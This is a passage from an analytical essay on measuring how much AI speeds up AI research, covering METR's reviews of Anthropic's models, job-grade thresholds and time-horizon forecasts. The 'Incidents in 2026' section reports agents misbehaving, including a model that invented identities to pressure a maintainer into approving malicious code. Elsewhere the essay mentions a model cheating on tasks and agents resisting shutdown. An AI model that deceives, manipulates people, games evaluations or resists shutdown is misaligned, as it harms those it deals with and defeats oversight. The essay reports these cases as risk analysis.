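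This is strong evidence against waiting until AI can replace a whole research staff, but much weaker evidence about the entry-level grade. Few entry-level researchers make highly significant contributions to a training run by themselves either, so the models may or may not have reached that grade by October. METR was asking about acceleration and full automation, and didn't try to determine whether the models had reached the entry-level grade.

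### Does acceleration require near-substitution?

In April, Anthropic inferred that Mythos Preview hadn't dramatically accelerated research. Its main reason was that the model didn't seem close to substituting for staff. That inference is sound only if dramatic acceleration requires a model that can nearly replace researchers. One reason to think so, given in Anthropic's policy, is that doubling everyone's productivity would not double progress.

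Cotra estimates that research labour might have to increase roughly tenfold to double the pace of AI progress. Progress depends on computing power for training as well as on algorithms, so if only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their labour and that computing power are equally important, labour has to increase by the square of the improvement in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra then raises the figure to roughly 10 because researchers who work faster use up the easy ideas sooner.

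Whether a model could multiply a researcher's output that much without replacing the researcher depends on how the parts of the job fit together. METR (2026) gives a formula for the gain, *U*, when AI speeds up only coding:

*U* = [*βg*^(*σ*−1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ*−1))

Here *β* is the share of a researcher's time that went on coding before AI, and *g* is how many times faster coding becomes. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else, such as ideas and analysis. At *σ* = 0, a project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. At *σ* = 1, the formula becomes *U* = *g*^*β*. If researchers spent half their time coding, the gains are:

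| Elasticity *σ* | Coding 10 times as fast | Coding 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× |
| 2 | 5.5× | 50.5× |

Anthropic's view makes sense in the top row. Even instant coding can at most double a researcher's output, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. To multiply output by 4 to 9, AI would have to take over 75% to 89% of what researchers used to spend their time on, which is close to substitution. But in the second row, AI could multiply output by 10 without doing any of the other half. For example, a researcher might run all 20 possible experiments instead of thinking hard about which ones to run.

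Nobody knows which row describes AI research, so METR tested a range. METR's *Notes* summarises Thomas Kwa's argument that the gain at Anthropic is plausibly above 2×. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. At *σ* = 1, people don't change how they divide their time, so coding has become eight times as fast. If coding took up half their time, the gain is √8, or about 2.8. This may be too high, because AI can write more code than a task needs, and eight times as much code isn't necessarily eight times as useful.

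METR had already rejected the link between acceleration and substitution in its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report. Its example was a laboratory where AI systems do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results, while people still set the overall direction.

The November assessment supports METR's view, but the two sides may be closer than they look. If Cotra is right that labour at Anthropic is effectively 10 times as productive, and if work comes in fixed proportions, AI must have taken over at least 90% of the work that used to fill researchers' time. AI would then be close to replacing researchers as measured by hours but not by job level, because the people who do the remaining 10% still decide what to try and whether to believe the result. A manager asked whether the model could replace those people would say no, but that answer would not show how fast the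 laboratory was moving.

### Who can tell when a threshold is crossed

Someone also has to notice when a model reaches a threshold. METR couldn't establish an upper limit for Mythos 5's abilities in June because it didn't have enough hard tasks. It had already struggled to measure an early version of Mythos Preview in March, when the 95% interval for the time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. For human workers, that range spans everyone from a person who can work unsupervised for a day to one who can do so for more than a week.

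Measuring acceleration avoids arguments about what counts as a junior researcher, but the public still may not get a clear answer. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in its public Risk Report in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. In a private version, it gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that an overall acceleration above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

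METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger, so a crossed threshold shouldn't be reported as a disaster.

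By November, Anthropic was telling investors in a stock-market filing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't contribute to the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic had already met it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for applying the policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

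Outsiders are in a worse position because they mostly see released models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) argues that the public models alone were consistent with a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. Scores for Anthropic's unreleased models made a lasting change in the rate more likely. Even well-informed people had expected less. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year.

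So the difficulty of noticing acceleration is no reason to prefer job grades to measures of it, since the evidence for either is mostly inside the company. An outside reviewer who gets access can report a rate, such as 1.97, and explain where it came from, whereas the dispute over Opus 4.6 depended on what a handful of employees had meant by "unlikely".

### Measuring the effect directly

For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Only the answer to the first question can serve as a warning, because by the time there is good evidence on the second, the acceleration has happened. In its recent evaluations for Anthropic, including this one, METR did not ask which job a model could hold.

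A randomised trial comparing how fast people work with and without AI would normally be the best way to measure such an effect. METR began one with software developers in August 2025, but the results became unreliable. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would underestimate its benefits. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. And it couldn't properly measure the time of people who ran several agents on different tasks at once.

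The fixed-task trial that METR published in November avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. Participants using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight. Because the task stays the same, METR could repeat the trial whenever a better model appears and combine the speed-ups. If the next model gave another speed-up of 1.8 times, its users would be roughly 3.2 times as fast as those using Opus 4.6.

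A speed-up for one worker does not translate directly into faster AI progress. If labour and computing power matter equally, as Cotra assumes, making researchers 1.8 times as productive would make algorithms improve only about √1.8 ≈ 1.3 times as fast. The trial also counts active human time, so an agent that works alone overnight saves the person those hours even though the laboratory still has to wait for the result.

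Asking people how much faster they feel is easier but less reliable. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra, whose own estimate is 10, finds the similarity striking. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and its earlier finding that developers misjudge their own speed is a good reason to do the same.

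### Incidents in 2026

Agents had caused trouble before OpenAI declared in September that it had an AI intern, which suggests that serious harm does not require a high grade. Fortune reported that by mid-October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. METR (2026) has investigated how agents behaved in one hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

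Models from other developers that could not hold a researcher's job have also behaved badly. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5, the model that METR had judged probably unable to automate multi-week research, invented identities during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Bot Mutiny, it used them to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm. Even so, an employer would treat this conduct by a junior employee as far more serious than writing slow code. Neither a time horizon nor a skills test would have predicted it.

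People can also do harm with agents well below expert level. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This is consistent with the number and cost of attempts mattering more than the skill behind each one.

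These incidents don't refute every version of the argument. People chose the targets in many of the cyberattacks, so those attacks are poor evidence of what agents would do by themselves. A defender of job grades could also accept that moderate harm comes early but still argue that a disaster would require something like a competent professional, and there have been no disasters to test this claim. But a company that wants to prevent incidents like those of 2026 needs to control what its agents can access and monitor what they do, and it can't wait until the agents reach a certain grade.

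### Grades as early triggers

The best defence of job grades is that people who don't build AI can understand them. Company directors and legislators know roughly what a junior researcher does, so they can ask sensible questions if told that a model may soon be able to do that job. They can't easily judge what an acceleration of 1.97 on an internal index means. A rule may work better if the people enforcing it understand it, even if it is less accurate than one they would have to take on trust.

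A job level can also give a warning before anyone can measure the effect. It takes months to see a change in how fast an index is rising, but staff can notice within weeks that a model has started doing work they would have given to a new hire. Anthropic's old entry-level threshold might have required a full account of the risks before progress doubled. The newer test of replacing all its researchers almost certainly wouldn't have, although the policy's separate test for acceleration might have.

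The confidence a trigger needs depends on the action it sets off. Suppose that missing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as doing an unnecessary safety review. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, the review is worth doing when 100*p* > 1 − *p*, which is any chance above about 1%. A survey whose lowest answer is "less than 50%" can't help with that decision. A vague report that a model is getting close to junior level could be enough to start the review, though it would be far too weak to show that a model is safe.

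Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview. Early signs during training suggested that the model's general capabilities would be very strong, so for the first time the company held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely, in case it damaged internal systems. Anthropic didn't have to decide which job the model could do before holding the review.

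## Forecasts that extrapolate human task length

A company that wants safeguards ready before it builds a dangerous model needs some idea of when that model will arrive. Many forecasters estimate the date by extrapolating time horizons. They take the longest horizon measured so far, assume it will keep doubling, and calculate when it will be long enough that AI could do a whole job.

The calculation needs the current horizon *H*, the doubling time *d*, the horizon *R* at which the forecaster would count the job as automated, and a factor *g* for the gap between benchmark tasks and real work. The waiting time is then

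*T* = *d* × log₂(*gR*/*H*)

### From 40 hours to a work year

The obvious starting point is METR's November figure of about 40 hours. If there is no gap between benchmarks and real work (*g* = 1), reaching a work month of 167 hours takes log₂(167/40) ≈ 2.1 doublings, and a work year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6. If Naam's factor of 33 is right, agents need another log₂ 33 ≈ 5 doublings before they do equally well on a company's own tasks. (Naam calculated it for 80% horizons, so applying it here is only rough.)

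| Required horizon | Doublings | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work month, no gap | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| Work year, no gap | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| Work month, gap of 33 | 7.1 | 26 months | 50 months |
| Work year, gap of 33 | 10.7 | 38 months | 75 months |

Counting from November 2026, these dates run from mid-2027 to early 2033.

Errors in the starting horizon matter least. If METR's 40 hours should be 20, every forecast date is one doubling time later. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a curve-fitting mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction delays a forecast by only about five weeks at the faster doubling time.

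The doubling time is harder to choose. One reason to expect a return to the slower rate is that companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly only while it was a small part of their computing budgets. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet. But the faster rate may apply only to some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers.

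A constant gap between benchmarks and real work only pushes back the forecast dates, but Naam argues that the gap is growing. Naam's comparison of OpenAI's internal work with an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September gives a ratio of 133, which adds two more doublings. If the gap doubled every time the benchmark horizon did, agents would make no progress on real work, however fast the benchmark horizon grew.

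### How long a task counts as a job

Nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to a job. METR's Thomas Kwa asks what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that the AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the project with no feedback. METR's original task suite can't settle this, because none of its tasks involve going back and forth with a person.

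The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. Its December 2025 forecasting model predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters had to choose the time horizon such an AI would need. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, at first assumed an 80% horizon of three years. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. At his four-month doubling time, the change brings the Automated Coder forward by about six months.

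Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% also adds seven to nine months, at the faster doubling rate, to a forecast that starts from METR's 40 hours. Horizons at 80% reliability have typically been four to six times shorter than those at 50%, a gap of two to 2.6 doublings.

### Whether doublings get easier

So far, every doubling has taken the same time. Suppose instead that each one takes *q* times as long as the last. The time for *n* doublings is then

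*T* = *d*(1 − *qⁿ*) / (1 − *q*)

The AI Futures model applies a factor like this to effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Its effect is easier to see in months. With a first doubling of 3.6 months, the waiting times are:

| Required horizon | *q* = 0.9 | *q* = 1 | *q* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work year, no gap | 16 months | 20 months | 26 months |
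| Work year, gap of 33 | 24 months | 38 months | 64 months |

At *q* = 0.9, the horizon would pass every finite length within 36 months, so it would make little difference whether an Automated Coder needed a one-year or a 100-year horizon. At *q* = 1.1, each extra doubling of the required horizon would add more time than the one before.

According to Kwa, changing this one assumption in the AI Futures model can move the forecast date of the first Automated Coder to anywhere between 2028 and 2050. One of the model's builders replied that the date could be even later, since the model allows doublings to get harder. The builder added that a purely exponential trend gave 2035 on their own settings.

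There is a good argument that doublings must eventually get easier. An AI that could do everything a person can would have an infinite horizon, which doubling at a steady rate would never reach. But this doesn't show when doublings will start to get easier.

Cotra suggests that agents' time horizons could soon start growing faster than exponentially. People can usually split a months-long software project into parts, so agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. One of Cotra's colleagues proposed measuring a task by how many calendar days a large team would need for it. For tasks of up to about 20 hours, a team is hardly faster than one person, but for longer projects it can be much faster. If a task's difficulty for AI depends on team time, horizons measured in hours of one person's work should start growing faster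 than exponentially at about the level agents have now reached. Cotra doubts that splitting up projects will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

The data are inconclusive. METR found that an exponential curve fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. This is evidence against a strong version of the idea, but not against a mild one. With *q* = 0.95, a doubling time of seven months would fall to four after 11 doublings, about as much as it has fallen since METR's first estimate. A single jump in 2024 would also explain the observed fall.

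### How the AI Futures forecast has changed

In the spring of 2026, the AI Futures Project still considered METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI would automate coding. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland shortened his from 5.5 months to 4.5. Mostly as a result, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

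By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were less happy with the method. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knew which finite horizon, if any, corresponded to an Automated Coder, and because people disagreed so much about whether doublings would get easier. They now gave the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

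An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so the simplest version of this forecast assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

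The endpoint of this forecast is clearer than with time horizons, but the starting value is much less certain. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in an April survey, and starting from that value would shorten the forecast to 13 months. A METR study had found an uplift as low as 1.04, which would lengthen the forecast to 44 months, though METR thought its result was too low.

AI Futures Project also extrapolated the revenue of AI companies. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence, but it is a weak reason because the same people chose the inputs for every method. The group acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

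The latest revision, from 10 November, is much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. Such a system is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecasts in the group, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

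Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. They calculate that it implies AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast, which they had given a less than 4% chance even in their most aggressive August forecast. The simple extrapolations they list extend trends in AI's research judgement, in employees' reports of their own speed-up and in how many research tasks Anthropic has automated, and give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. None of them uses task length. When they keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median is February 2027.

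The group published quickly and warned that there might be errors. The revision also depends heavily on one uncertain estimate, and since a single report moved the forecast this far, it could move back just as quickly. But ignoring the report because the old model hadn't predicted it would have been worse.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated in 2025 that agents would reach a one-month horizon in 2030, and Kwa still thought in January 2026 that this extrapolation had held up well. That date now looks too late, because agents will reach a one-month horizon in mid-2027 if the November horizon and doubling time are right.

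The error came from the choice of doubling time. The best horizon rose from about one hour in early 2025 to about 40 hours some 20 months later. Doubling every seven months would have produced a sevenfold increase in that time, and doubling every four months a 32-fold one. The 2025 paper had noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but it had only six models on which to base that. The better forecast was therefore in the paper, with less evidence behind it than the main one. (METR also changed the tasks, so part of the 40-fold increase may come from the new suite.)

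Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls finding some arguments for very fast progress in 2025 fairly compelling. Such progress could have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, as those arguments assumed, but this didn't produce a very large jump.

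On 14 January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Cotra had adjusted upward from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Five weeks later, METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. In March, Cotra guessed over 100 hours instead.

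METR's November figure of 40 hours is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below the March guess. Cotra may have overcorrected, but the March guess was about the kind of software tasks in METR's older suite, which could no longer measure horizons that long. METR's June result for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11 or 71 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating, so it could have supported either forecast.

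A forecast can also go wrong when it uses another index to fill a gap in the measurements. In spring 2026, one forecaster estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 87 hours. Anthropic had reported that scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 4.28 times as fast as before in the two months since Opus 4.6. The forecaster treated those two months as 8.6 months of ordinary progress, or 2.86 doublings at one doubling every three months. Starting from 12 hours, this gives 12 × 2^2.86 ≈ 87 hours.

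METR's interval for an early version of the model was 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR considered anything above 16 hours unreliable. Other ways of converting the same scores give horizons much lower than 87 hours. The forecaster read the increase off a chart as about eight points, which had previously taken around six months. Counting that as two doublings gives a horizon of 48 hours, and Epoch's original rate of five points per doubling gives 36 hours. The 87-hour figure therefore came largely from fitting a growth rate to a single jump.

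The same forecaster calculated that if horizons then doubled every month, they would exceed 11,000 hours by the end of 2026, or over five years of full-time work. The forecaster thought this unlikely, and the figure now looks wrong by a factor of more than 200.

The *AI 2027* scenario has a mixed record. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later data raised this to about 75%. In November, the group behind the scenario judged that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of it. Forecasters aren't ideal judges of their own forecasts, but these predictions were specific enough to be proved wrong.

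Checking the next forecasts will cost more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars. Without such measurements, forecasters may end up testing their predictions against other people's estimates.

### From longer horizons to automated jobs

A forecaster who extrapolates task length claims that horizons will keep growing on trend and that some particular horizon will mean AI can do a job or has become dangerous. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. Horizons have grown exponentially for years, and extrapolations one or two years ahead have mostly been off by a factor of less than ten, while horizons grew from seconds to days. The AI Futures Project relied on this trend for so long because no other trend in AI capability is as easy to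 put in terms of human work.

There is much weaker evidence that a given horizon means automation. Kwa explains that converting a horizon into a research speed-up would require measuring how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and writing code themselves on tasks of different lengths. This would take detailed records of people at work, which a benchmark doesn't provide.

According to Naam's figures, agents at OpenAI and Google do much worse than benchmark horizons suggest. Yet the AI Futures model, which based its capability estimates partly on horizons, underestimated how much AI would speed up research at Anthropic. Both can be true because agents that often need help can still save people a lot of time. The companies may also differ, and Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing comparable records.

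Naam accepts that forecasters did their best when they had only benchmarks, but thinks they should now switch to data from real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects more to how people use the chart. They often post it online to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, a claim about jobs that the chart doesn't test.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar objection to the November forecast, despite earlier endorsing most of METR's findings on Anthropic. Faster AI research is evidence that AI could automate AI research, but it doesn't show that an automated researcher would quickly lead to AI that beats experts at nearly everything. Building such AI might require data from fields where experiments are slow. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration,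 since METR ruled out only faster growth in the computing power used for training.

Forecasts of when agents will become dangerous have even less evidence behind them. One could enter the horizon an agent would need to keep copies of itself running while people tried to shut them down, but nobody has tested how that ability relates to a time horizon. A company can still use the early dates for planning. If a safeguard takes a year to build and might be needed once agents reach a one-month horizon, the company would already be late in starting it, because the fastest row of the table puts that horizon seven months away.
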